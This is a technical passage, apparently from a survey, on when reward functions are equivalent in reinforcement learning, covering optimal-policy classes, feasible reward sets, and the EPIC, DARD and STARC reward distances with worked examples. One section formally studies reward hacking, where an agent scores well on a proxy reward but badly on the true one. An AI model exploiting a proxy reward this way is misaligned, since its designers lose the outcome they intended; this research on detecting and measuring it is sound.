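The plane from the previous section has two coordinates, the detour's and the gamble's advantages over the direct route. In this plane, the three classes with a single optimal action are wedges, the two-way ties are the rays between them, and the full tie is the point where they all meet. A tie requires the best actions to have exactly equal values. If the direct route's reward is 1.8001 instead of 1.8, it is the only optimal action, so a designer who picked rewards at random would practically never produce a tie.

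Larger environments have far more classes. In a grid with 100 cells and 4 actions, each cell has 15 possible sets of optimal actions. Every combination of these sets can occur, because with ψ = 0 we can assign a reward of 0 to the actions in the chosen sets and −1 to the rest. The grid therefore has 15¹⁰⁰ classes, roughly 4 × 10¹¹⁷. About 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ of them, one for each deterministic policy, have a single optimal action in every cell.

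### Cones that meet at the zero reward

Each class is a convex cone, which means that adding two of its members, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another member. When two rewards have the same optimal actions, their optimality conditions hold with equality at those actions and with strict inequality at all others. Adding the rewards and their value functions preserves both the equalities and the strict inequalities, so the summed reward has the same optimal actions. For example, adding the original reward to the one with the million-point penalty gives values of −999,999 for direct, −98.2 for the detour and −100.1 for the gamble, so the detour is still best.

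If two rewards have different optimal policies, their sum can have an optimal policy that is optimal under neither. Suppose one person's reward makes the direct route worth 10, the detour 9 and the gamble 0, while another person's makes them worth 0, 9 and 10. The detour is not optimal under either reward, but under their sum it is worth 18 and the other two actions are worth 10 each.

The zero reward lies on the boundary of every class, because multiplying any reward by a small enough positive number brings it as close to zero as we like without changing its class. The zero reward belongs to the full tie, where every policy is optimal, but a tiny change can move it into any other class. For instance, a reward of 0.0001 for gambling, with all other rewards at zero, makes gambling the only optimal action.

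### Ng and Russell's inequality

The question of which rewards make a policy optimal is older than this theorem. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* answered it in 2000 for rewards that depend only on the state. Relabel the actions so that the given policy takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state, and let P_a be the same matrix for another action a. With R as the list of state rewards and I as the identity matrix, the policy is optimal if and only if

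(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry, for every other action a.

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this from the Bellman equation. The values of the policy that always takes action 1 satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal if action 1 maximises R(s) + γE[V(s′)] in every state. R(s) is the same for all actions, so it drops out, leaving P₁V ≥ P_aV for every action a. Substituting the formula for V gives (P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

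In the three-state example with the earlier state rewards (r_A on leaving A and r_B on leaving B), the values of B and C under the detour policy are r_B and 0. The detour is at least as good as the direct route if r_B − 0 ≥ 0, and at least as good as the gamble if r_B − 0.5r_B ≥ 0. Both conditions reduce to r_B ≥ 0, and r_A can be any number.

State rewards can therefore produce only three of the seven classes: the detour alone, the direct route alone and the full tie. The designer also can no longer choose ψ freely. A state reward is the same for every action at A, so the designer cannot lower the reward for the direct route alone, and keeping the detour optimal requires ψ(B) ≥ 0. Choosing ψ(B) = −10 worked earlier because the rewards could differ between actions.

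The inequality is not strict, so rewards with ties also satisfy it, including the zero reward.

### Feasible reward sets

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, study the feasible reward set, the rewards that make an expert's policy optimal, for state-action rewards. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* had described this set implicitly, through an inequality that each candidate must pass. As *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, the 2021 paper describes it explicitly, with a formula that generates its members. With discounting the formula is

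r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − A(s, a) × [1 if the expert never takes a in s, otherwise 0],

for any function V of the state and any non-negative A. This is nearly the formula with ψ and the gaps. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise reads the terms in V as reward shaping, and extends the set to pairs of a reward and a discount factor for cases where the observer doesn't know γ.

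The one difference is that A may be 0 for an action the expert never takes, whereas the gap of a suboptimal action must be positive. So the feasible reward set includes rewards under which some untaken actions are also optimal. If the observer requires A to be positive for every untaken action, the set contains only rewards whose optimal actions are exactly the expert's.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the version for a fixed number of steps, in which V and A may differ from step to step. They also study how much the feasible set changes when the observer's transition probabilities are slightly wrong. They define the distance between two rewards as the largest difference between corresponding entries. The distance between two sets is then the greatest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest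 reward in the other. All rewards lie between −1 and 1.

For state-action rewards, small errors in T provably move the set only a little. In a two-step process where the observer knows which actions the expert takes and the probabilities for each action are off by at most 0.01 in total, the two sets are at most about 0.04 apart. This is consistent with the earlier result about small changes in T, which needed unbounded rewards that depend on the next state.

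The guarantee fails if rewards can depend only on the state. A variation on one of the paper's examples shows why. Suppose the only choice at A is between two gambles, which land in B with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5025, and the expert takes the second. This choice implies r_B ≥ 0. An observer who believes the second probability is 0.4975 concludes instead that r_B ≤ 0. If r_B is really 1, the nearest reward the observer considers possible has r_B = 0. The distance between them is 1 for any error that reverses which gamble is more likely to land in B, however small the error is. An observer who allows state-action rewards can keep r_B = 1 and explain the choice with an extra reward of 0.00225 for the second gamble.

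### What a single optimal policy leaves out

An observer who sees an agent take the detour and knows only that this is optimal cannot tell whether another action is equally good. Four of the seven classes are consistent with this: the detour alone, both two-way ties that include it, and the three-way tie. An observer who knows all the optimal policies can identify the class.

A single optimal policy determines the whole set of optimal policies if it gives positive probability to every optimal action. Skalse and colleagues call such a policy maximally supportive, and prove that it determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. For example, if an agent with such a policy tosses a coin between the detour and the direct route, those two are tied and the gamble is worse. The exact probabilities add no information, since an optimal agent may divide its choices among tied actions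 in any way. Skalse and colleagues have to assume that the agent's probabilities depend only on the set of optimal actions, because otherwise the agent could encode the entire reward function in the decimals of one probability.

Without maximal support, the rewards no longer fall into separate classes. The detour is optimal under both the original reward and the zero reward. The zero reward also shares an optimal policy with any reward under which only the direct route is optimal, but the original reward does not. "Sharing an optimal policy" is therefore not an equivalence relation, and no set of transformations can describe it.

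The assumption of maximal support may be wrong, but the two possible mistakes are not equally harmful. Suppose the direct route actually gives a reward of 1.8, so that it ties with the detour, and the demonstrator happens to take only the detour. An observer who assumes maximal support wrongly concludes that the direct route is worse. An agent trained on the inferred reward then takes the detour, which is still optimal.

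Suppose the original reward is the true one and the observer allows for unseen ties. The zero reward then fits the observations, and an agent trained on it may gamble and earn 0.9 instead of 1.8.

Inferring the exact class is more demanding than training a good agent. Skalse and Abate prove that if an observer assumes maximal support but the demonstrator follows any other rule, the observer will infer the wrong class for at least some rewards.

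### States the agent never visits

The formula for the feasible set also assumes that the observer knows what the expert would do in every state. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) calls the earlier definitions too restrictive for this reason, and adds that no method can estimate the feasible set efficiently when the state space is large, even in some environments with a simple linear structure.

In the three-state example, an agent that takes the direct route never visits B. If B had several actions, the observer would not learn which of them was best. The rewards in B still can't vary without limit, because a valuable B would make the detour or the gamble attractive. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards for entering unvisited states may have to offset the value of those states. If the direct route has a reward of 1 and B has a value of 100, the direct route is the only optimal action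 as long as the detour's reward is less than 1 − 90 = −89 and the gamble's average reward is less than 1 − 45 = −44.

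## How do the notions of equivalence relate, from strictest to loosest?

For fixed T and γ, two rewards that are equivalent in one sense are also equivalent in every looser sense. Each looser notion allows equivalent rewards to differ in one more way than the notion before it.

| Two rewards have the same | They may differ by | Dimensions, three-state example | Dimensions, grid with 100 cells and 4 actions |
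|---|---|---|---|
| reward for every transition | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Q-function | redistribution | 1 | 39,600 |
| Boltzmann or entropy-regularised policy | the above and potential shaping | 3 | 39,700 |
| ranking of all policies | the above and positive rescaling | 4 | 39,701 |
| optimal policies | any optimality-preserving transformation | 5 | 40,000 |

Each dimension is the number of independent ways a designer can vary the reward without leaving its class. The dimensions apply to a reward with one optimal action in every state. The three-state column leaves out impossible transitions and the fixed reward of 0 in C. The last two rows restate the theorems of the previous two sections.

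The order of the chain follows from a point made by Skalse and colleagues. If B can be computed from A, every change of reward that preserves A also preserves B. The reward determines Q, Q determines the Boltzmann policy, that policy turns out to determine the ranking of policies, and the top of the ranking gives the optimal policies. Skalse and Abate note that other notions of equivalence need not form such a chain.

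Each row of the next table changes the original three-state reward in one way.

| Change | Q at A (direct, detour, gamble) | Q at B | Boltzmann policy at A | Strictest notion that still holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1.8, 0.9 | 2 | 0.242, 0.539, 0.219 | same reward |
| Gamble pays 10 for B and −10 for C | 1, 1.8, 0.9 | 2 | 0.242, 0.539, 0.219 | same Q |
| Shaping with Φ(B) = −10 | 1, 1.8, 0.9 | 12 | 0.242, 0.539, 0.219 | same Boltzmann policy |
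| All rewards doubled | 2, 3.6, 1.8 | 4 | 0.148, 0.731, 0.121 | same ranking |
| Gamble pays 0.6 for either outcome | 1, 1.8, 1.5 | 2 | 0.205, 0.457, 0.338 | same optimal policies |
| Direct pays 3 | 3, 1.8, 0.9 | 2 | 0.702, 0.212, 0.086 | none |

### Policies that reveal the size of the gaps

A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ⋆(s, a)), where β is positive. A larger β makes the agent favour better actions more strongly. The table uses β = 1.

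Under the original reward, the agent takes the detour about 2.23 times as often as the direct route. The logarithm of 2.23 is 0.8, the gap between the two values. An observer who knows β can recover every optimal advantage this way, by comparing each action's frequency with that of the most frequent action. Two rewards therefore have the same Boltzmann policy exactly when they have the same optimal advantages.

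If two rewards R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal advantages, they differ only by shaping and redistribution. Shaping R₁ with the potential V₁⋆ − V₂⋆ changes its optimal values to V₂⋆ and leaves its advantages unchanged, so its Q⋆ then equals that of R₂. Rewards with the same Q⋆ differ only by redistribution.

Doubling the reward doubles the gaps, so the agent takes the detour 73% of the time instead of 54%. Doubling β has the same effect. An observer who is wrong about β therefore infers a reward of the wrong size that still ranks all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that being wrong about β is the only mistake about a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator that is sure to leave the inferred ranking correct.

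An entropy-regularised agent maximises its return plus a bonus for acting randomly. Its policy has the same exponential form, but it uses a "soft" Q-function, which values the next state at

(1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s′, a′))

instead of at the value of its best action. The sum runs over the actions a′. In the three-state example the two policies coincide, because B and C offer only one action each. If B had two identical moves to C that each paid 2, the soft value of B would be 2 + log 2, about 2.69, and the detour would be worth 2.42 to this agent. It would then take the detour more often than a direct route that paid 2, even though the direct route would be optimal.

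Despite this difference, Skalse and colleagues prove that the entropy-regularised policy determines the reward up to the same two transformations. Two soft Q-functions give the same policy only if, in each state s, they differ by the same amount k(s) for every action. Adding k(s′) to every Q-value in the next state raises the value of the logarithmic formula by k(s′). The rewards, averaged over next states, must therefore differ by k(s) − γE[k(s′)], which is the average of potential shaping with Φ = −k.

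### Seven classes, thirteen classes, infinitely many

The three-state example has seven classes if we group rewards by their optimal actions, and thirteen if we group them by how they rank the three deterministic policies alone. Of those thirteen rankings, six have no ties, three have a tie for first place, three have a tie for last place, and one has all three policies tied.

All thirteen possible rankings of the three policies, including ties, occur. In the plane whose coordinates are the advantages of the detour and the gamble over the direct route, each pair of policies ties along a line through the origin. The three lines divide the plane into six wedges, six rays and the origin, which correspond to the thirteen rankings. If randomised policies are also ranked, every ray from the origin has its own ranking, so the wedges split further.

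| Optimal actions at A | Classes | Rankings of deterministic policies in each | Rankings of all policies in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 3 | infinitely many |
| Two | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **13** | **infinitely many** |

When the gamble gives a reward of 0.6, its value rises from 0.9 to 1.5. The detour is still the best action, but the gamble now ranks above the direct route.

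When two actions tie for first place, only the size of the third action's gap can vary, and rescaling accounts for that, so the optimal actions determine the whole ranking.

Skalse and Abate prove that, unless there is only one state with two actions, every environment has two rewards that share the same optimal policies but rank policies differently. Outside that exception, a finite environment has finitely many possible sets of optimal policies and infinitely many rankings, so some rankings must share a set. With one state and two actions there are only three rankings, and each has its own set of optimal actions: the first, the second, or both.

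The proof assumes that every state offers the same actions and that a reward can distinguish them. If we removed the gamble from the three-state example, the agent's only choice would be between the direct route and the detour. Rewards with the same optimal policies would then also rank all policies the same way, even though there are three states.

### The return of every trajectory

Two rewards can also give every episode the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the rewards differ by potential shaping with a potential of 0 in every starting state, except that rewards for transitions that can never occur may differ freely.

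This notion is a side branch of the chain because it neither implies an unchanged Q nor follows from one. Shaping with Φ(B) = −10 leaves every return from A unchanged but changes Q at B. Redistribution with rewards of 10 and −10 keeps Q but changes the returns of the gamble's two outcomes. If the agent can reach every state, this notion does imply an unchanged Boltzmann policy, because shaping preserves that policy, so the branch rejoins the chain there.

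Skalse and colleagues call such sources of information complementary. An observer who knew both Q and the return of every trajectory could use the returns to rule out redistribution and Q to rule out shaping. For γ below 1, Q and the returns together would determine the reward of every transition that can occur.

The order of the returns contains much less information than the returns themselves. If the direct route's return were 0.5 instead of 1, the trajectories would keep their order, but the direct route would be worse than the gamble's average return of 0.9. If the detour were unavailable, the optimal action would then change from the direct route to the gamble.

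A person's preferences between trajectories can reveal more about the reward if the person sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the odds of preferring one trajectory to another grow exponentially with β times the difference in their returns. With β = 1, the person prefers the detour to the direct route 69% of the time if the direct route's reward is 1, and 79% of the time if it is 0.5. Someone who never made mistakes would choose the detour every time in both cases, so their choices would not distinguish the two rewards.

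### Sharing at least one optimal policy

Sharing at least one optimal policy is a looser relation than any in the chain, but it is not an equivalence relation, as the previous section showed with the zero reward. Nonzero rewards can show this too. Suppose three rewards assign 1, 1.8 and 3 to the direct route. The optimal actions at A are then {detour}, {detour, direct} and {direct}. The first reward shares an optimal policy with the second, and the second with the third, but the first and third have none in common.

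This overlap is also why an observer cannot always identify the class from a demonstrator that omits some optimal actions. Skalse and Abate prove this by starting with a reward for which the demonstrator shows only some of the optimal actions. They then take a second reward for which those shown actions are the full optimal set. If the demonstrator shows the same set for the second reward, the observer cannot tell the two rewards apart. Otherwise, the demonstrator shows a still smaller set, and the argument repeats. It must stop because the demonstrator always shows at least one action in each state.

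### Rewards that never disagree

A designer who cannot preserve the ranking exactly might settle for a reward that never reverses it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study this condition. Reward hacking happens when an agent does well under an imperfect stand-in, or proxy, for the true reward and badly under the true reward itself. Two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

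J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are unhackable if they never rank two policies in strictly opposite orders. One may still give two policies equal expected return while the other gives one of them a higher return.

If the set contains all policies, this leniency makes almost no difference. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that two unhackable rewards then rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same expected return. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so the policies that tie with a given policy under one reward have occupancy measures on a flat surface through that policy's own. If the surfaces for two rewards differ, some nearby policy lies above one and below the other, so it is better than the given policy under one reward and worse under the other.

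The theorem needs only a small region of policies in which every action probability can vary a little, so it applies even if we consider only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. Suppose the true reward is the original one and the proxy raises the direct route's reward to 1.5, which doesn't change the order of the three deterministic policies. We can now compare two agents that usually take the detour.

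| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct 10% of the time, otherwise detour | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| Gamble 5% of the time, otherwise detour | 1.755 | 1.755 |

Both policies are within 0.1 of the optimum under either reward and take one action at least 90% of the time, but the two rewards rank them in opposite orders.

Unhackability is less restrictive on finite sets of policies. For the three deterministic policies, four of the thirteen rankings never reverse the original one: the original ranking, a tie between the detour and the direct route, a tie between the direct route and the gamble, and a tie among all three. However, unhackability is not transitive. A reward that puts the detour first and ties the other two is unhackable with both the original reward and the reward that makes the gamble worth 1.5. But the original reward and the 1.5 reward are hackable with each other, because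 they rank the gamble and the direct route in opposite orders.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues state that for any finite set with at least two policies that differ in occupancy measure, every reward has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently and does not tie them all. As worded, this is false for a set of exactly two policies. If a reward prefers one of them, any other reward must agree, reverse the preference or tie the two. The claim holds for the three policies of the example. The proof gradually changes the reward into its negative without passing through a reward that ties everything. The first change in the ranking must be a tie, and the reward at that point is the partner.

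The smallest worked example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, one leading to each state. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and γ is 0.5. The four deterministic policies are always going to 0, always going to 1, always staying put and always switching. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of these policies. In each of those 12, a designer can tie exactly two of the six pairs without tying all four policies.

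Both numbers follow from the four policies being points in a plane. As the reward's direction turns through a full circle, each of the six pairs of policies ties twice. These 12 ties separate 12 orderings, so each ordering lies between two ties.

The returns in this environment also satisfy

J(switch) − J(stay) = 2[J(go to 0) − J(stay)] + 2[J(go to 1) − J(stay)].

Suppose the ordering, from worst to best, is go to 0, stay, go to 1, switch. A designer can make the first two tie, for instance with returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5. But if staying and going to 1 tie, the last bracket is 0, so switching and going to 0 must both be better than staying or both worse. That contradicts the ordering unless all four tie.

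Natural simplifications can fail in the same way. In another example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms (an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen), each worth 1. If the robot's policies are deterministic, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot can randomise, the first proxy is hackable too. It ranks a 50% chance of cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen for certain, although the true value of the first is 0.5 and that of the second is 1.

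Skalse, Howe and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". One reversed pair of policies makes two rewards hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find those policies. In the table above, the loss is only 0.035 under the true reward. They suggest ignoring reversals below some threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition strict and applies it to just two policies, the optimal policy under a learned reward and a reference policy. Here, unhackability guarantees only that the two rewards do not rank these policies in opposite orders.

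### Which notion a use needs

If two rewards have the same optimal policies, a perfect optimiser does equally well with either, but an imperfect one may settle on a lower-ranked policy. Suppose a search never finds the detour. Under the original reward, it settles on the direct route, worth 1. Under the reward that makes the gamble worth 1.5, it settles on the gamble, which is worth 0.9 under the original.

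If two rewards rank all policies the same way, an agent that gets 90% of the way from the worst return to the best under one reward also gets 90% of the way under the other.

Preserving the ranking does not guarantee that an entropy-regularised learner keeps the same policy, because its policy also depends on the size of the rewards. A designer who doubles the rewards must also halve β to get the same policy.

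## How can one test whether two rewards are equivalent?

The Euclidean distance between two rewards, each treated as a list of numbers, can be a misleading measure of how far a reward learned from data is from the true one. In the three-state example, multiplying every reward by 10 gives a list at a distance of 20.1 from the original, although the two rank all policies the same way. Multiplying the original by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are only 0.0045 apart but rank all policies in opposite orders.

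Another method is to train an agent on the learned reward and score it under the true one. Gleave and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, that a bad score may come from failed training rather than a bad reward, and that a good score shows only that the learned reward works in the environment tested.

### Canonical forms

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a method in three steps:

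1. Replace each reward by a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide the canonical form by its size, so that positive rescaling makes no difference. A canonical form that is 0 everywhere stays as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The first step can use any fixed policy π, such as choosing every action with equal probability. The canonical form is

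c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where V is the value function of π under R, and the average runs over the next states S′ of action a. This is the advantage of a under π. Shaping and redistribution leave it unchanged, as earlier sections showed. Conversely, c(R) is what one gets by shaping R with the potential V and averaging over next states. So if two rewards have the same canonical form, one can get from the first to the second by shaping and redistribution.

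The table shows the results of applying the method to the original reward and to a transformed copy, made by adding 10 and −10 to the gamble's two outcomes, shaping with Φ(B) = −10, and then tripling everything.

| | Original | Disguised copy |
|---|---|---|
| direct | 1 | 3 |
| detour | 0 | −27 |
| gamble, lands in B | 0 | 3 |
| gamble, lands in C | 0 | −30 |
| move on, B to C | 2 | 36 |
| Q at A (direct, detour, gamble) | 1, 1.8, 0.9 | 3, 5.4, 2.7 |
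| V(A) under the random policy | 1.23 | 3.7 |
| Advantages at A | −0.23, 0.57, −0.33 | −0.7, 1.7, −1 |
| Size of the advantages | 0.70 | 2.09 |
| Normalised form | −0.33, 0.81, −0.48 | −0.33, 0.81, −0.48 |

The size here is the square root of the sum of squares. The advantages at B and C are 0 because the agent has only one action there. The two normalised forms are equal, so the distance is 0 and the rewards are order-equivalent.

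Other canonical forms also work. One is the reward with the smallest sum of squares among all those that differ from the original only by shaping and redistribution. It is the component of the original reward parallel to the polytope of occupancy measures. One can also normalise by the gap between the best and worst policies' expected returns.

These distances test whether two rewards rank policies the same way, which is a stricter condition than having the same optimal policies. To test only whether the optimal policies are the same, one has to solve both problems and compare the optimal actions in every state.

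### Three formulas

Gleave and colleagues had proposed the first such distance in 2020. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its canonical form is

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions, with the same distribution for S and S′. The averages estimate the potentials of s and s′ and cancel them. If Φ̄ is the average potential, shaping changes the three averaged terms by

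[γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′)] + [Φ(s) − γΦ̄] + [γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄] = Φ(s) − γΦ(s′),

which is exactly the opposite of what it adds to R(s, a, s′).

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when one canonical form is a positive multiple of the other, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when one is a negative multiple of the other.

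EPIC needs no transition function, because the next states don't come from T. The price is that one must know the reward for moves that never happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A reward learned from data may assign any number to that. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), has nearly the same formula:

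R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a next state that T gives for s and A, and S″ is one that T gives for s′ and A. In the three-state example, with random actions, DARD gives −0.23 for the direct route, 0.57 for the detour, and 0.57 or −1.23 for the gamble, depending on which state it leads to. The gamble's average is −0.33, so these values match the advantages, except that DARD gives each outcome of the gamble its own value.

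| Method | Changes that leave the distance at 0 | What it needs to know about T |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, rescaling | Nothing |
| DARD | Shaping, rescaling | A model of T, which may be learned |
| STARC | Shaping, rescaling, redistribution | T, or the ability to sample from it |

The missing redistribution matters in the example. Suppose the original reward gives 1 for the direct route and 2 for moving on from B wherever the agent lands, and that all states, available actions and next states are equally likely. If the reward is changed to give 10 when the gamble leads to B and −10 when it leads to C, its EPIC distance from the original is about 0.48, although the two rewards rank all policies the same way at even odds. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose, because the two rewards do differ for a designer who expects the odds to change. The STARC distance of 0 holds only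 for the T used to compute it.

### What a small distance guarantees

Regret is the return an agent loses by following one policy instead of a better one. Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows a policy that is optimal under R₂, its regret under R₁ is at most

16K ‖R₁‖ (1 − γ)⁻¹ × (EPIC distance).

‖R₁‖ is the size of R₁, and K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. The bound holds for any T, including untested ones, as long as the coverage is adequate, but it is very loose. With uniform coverage of a grid with 100 cells and 4 actions, K can be as high as 40,000, which makes the factor in front of ‖R₁‖ 6.4 million at γ = 0.9. Still, the theorem establishes that the regret goes to 0 as the distance does.

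Skalse, Motwani and colleagues ask for more. They compare any two policies, not just optimal ones, and measure the loss against the range of R₁, the gap between its best and worst policy. They call a distance d sound if some constant U satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (range of R₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

whenever R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. A sound distance that is small therefore rules out large losses. A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L for which some such pair of policies loses at least L × (range of R₁) × d(R₁, R₂). A large distance then always means that R₂ can mislead someone. Every STARC distance is both.

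The proof of soundness first compares the normalised rewards. If they differ by at most ε on every transition, the returns of any policy differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). A policy that scores at least as high as another under R₂ can therefore be worse under normalised R₁ by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Undoing the normalisation multiplies this loss by the size of R₁'s canonical form, which is at most a constant times the range.

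The argument for completeness builds on the earlier one about tied policies. Policies that tie under R₂ lie on a flat surface. Return under R₁ varies along that surface, and it varies more as the angle between the two rewards grows.

The next table shows both properties in the example. Each row compares the original reward with another reward, and the last column gives the worst loss as a share of the original range of 0.9.

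| Compared with the original reward | Distance | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised copy | 0 | 0% |
| ±1 reward | 0.25 | 25% |
| Direct pays 1.5 | 0.60 | 56% |
| Gamble pays 0.6 | 0.75 | 67% |
| Direct pays 3 | 1.40 | 95% |
| Negative of the original | 2 | 100% |

In the third row, an agent that takes the detour two thirds of the time and otherwise gambles earns 1.5 under both rewards. The direct route also earns 1.5 under the second reward, but only 1 under the original. Someone who trusted the second reward would see no harm in switching to the direct route, but would lose 0.5 under the original reward, out of a range of 0.9. In every row with a nonzero distance, the loss divided by the range is between 0.5 and 1.02 times the distance.

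Any two sound and complete distances differ only by bounded factors, so for fixed T and γ there is little to improve except the constants.

EPIC is neither sound nor complete. Soundness fails, for example, if we take the original reward and its negative and add to each 1,000 for a gamble that lands in B and −1,000 for one that lands in C. With the sampling assumed earlier, the EPIC distance between the results is about 0.003, because the large added rewards dominate both. At even odds the added rewards average 0, so the two results rank all policies in opposite orders. The EPIC bound still holds, but only because ‖R₁‖ is now enormous. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues argue that the range is a better measure, since it is the most the agent can gain or lose.

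Completeness fails because EPIC can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank policies identically under every T, such as the earlier pair for a single action, which swapped 1 and 0.5. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy has zero regret.

Wulfe and colleagues prove that shaping does not change the DARD distance, but they give no regret bound. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues add that DARD's transformation is not itself a form of shaping, so the transformed reward may rank policies differently from the original reward. They also construct an environment in which two rewards differ only on impossible transitions but have a positive DARD distance.

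### How well the distances predicted regret

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where a point had to move around a wall to a goal. They learned rewards with four methods and trained agents on each. Two of the learned rewards had EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward, and agents trained on them earned returns of −5.5 and −5.6, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents earned −27.3 and −30.7. When the wall moved, the first two rewards still worked and the other two still failed.

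They also designed a reward to make the method fail. It matched the true reward except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. With transitions from a randomly acting agent, which seldom went there, its distance from the true reward was only 0.017, although agents trained on it scored −30.4. Adding transitions from an expert raised the distance to 0.40, because the mixture also covered the region behind the wall.

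Wulfe and colleagues found cases where EPIC ranked learned rewards in the wrong order. In a simulated robot arm task, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for a reward learned from preferences (0.165) than for one fitted directly to reward values (0.182), but agents trained on the first scored 33 and agents trained on the second scored 82. The DARD distances, 0.064 and 0.050, were in the right order. DARD did badly in the maze, however, where neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards and small errors in the learned reward dominate the comparison. For one fairly accurate reward, the DARD distance was 0.195 and the EPIC distance was 0.015. When the researchers made each time step five times longer, the DARD distance fell to 0.016.

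In the largest comparison, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues computed how closely different reward distances correlated with the regret of optimal policies, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the advantage-based STARC distance. The results also depended on how size and distance were measured. Summing absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one combination of measures lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052.

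In a continuous robot arm task, the STARC distance had to be estimated from samples. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy of it, 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, but the shaped copy's real distance is 0, and its equivalence could not be recognized from the estimate. Noise increases the estimated distance, so a value well above 0 is weak evidence against equivalence.

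### Use and criticism since 2025

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends these distances for data sets that already contain the true rewards, because this avoids training a policy. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) builds on EPIC to learn rewards from images, using a version of its formula for rewards that do not depend on the action.

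Most data sets contain only a small share of the possible transitions, and Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) argue in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that this makes both EPIC and DARD less accurate. In a 10 × 10 grid where the agent can only step to a neighbouring cell, fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 conceivable transitions can occur. EPIC's averages cancel shaping only if they run over the same next states for every cell. If each cell's average covers only its own neighbours, some of the shaping remains. Their distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds further averages to reduce this error. They report that it recognised rewards from the same agent better than the earlier distances did, in domains that included StarCraft II and hospital records.

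They also object that STARC requires value functions, when the point of comparing rewards directly was to avoid such work. The objection has some merit in large environments, where a neural network has to approximate V. But the policy stays fixed, so one only has to evaluate it, not search for a better one.

EPIC can also measure how much a reward changes between versions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write reward code, train agents on it and revise it. Further rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because they mostly tuned the weights of existing reward terms, and the paper cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence. Its results also show that the reference reward supplied with an environment may be a poor standard to measure distances from. On two simulated humanoid tasks, walking and crawling,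 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural.

### Making a learned reward easier to read

All these distances need a second reward. Often there is no true reward to compare with, so someone has to inspect the learned one. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) makes this easier by searching the learned reward's equivalence class for the member that a person can read most easily, rather than for a canonical form.

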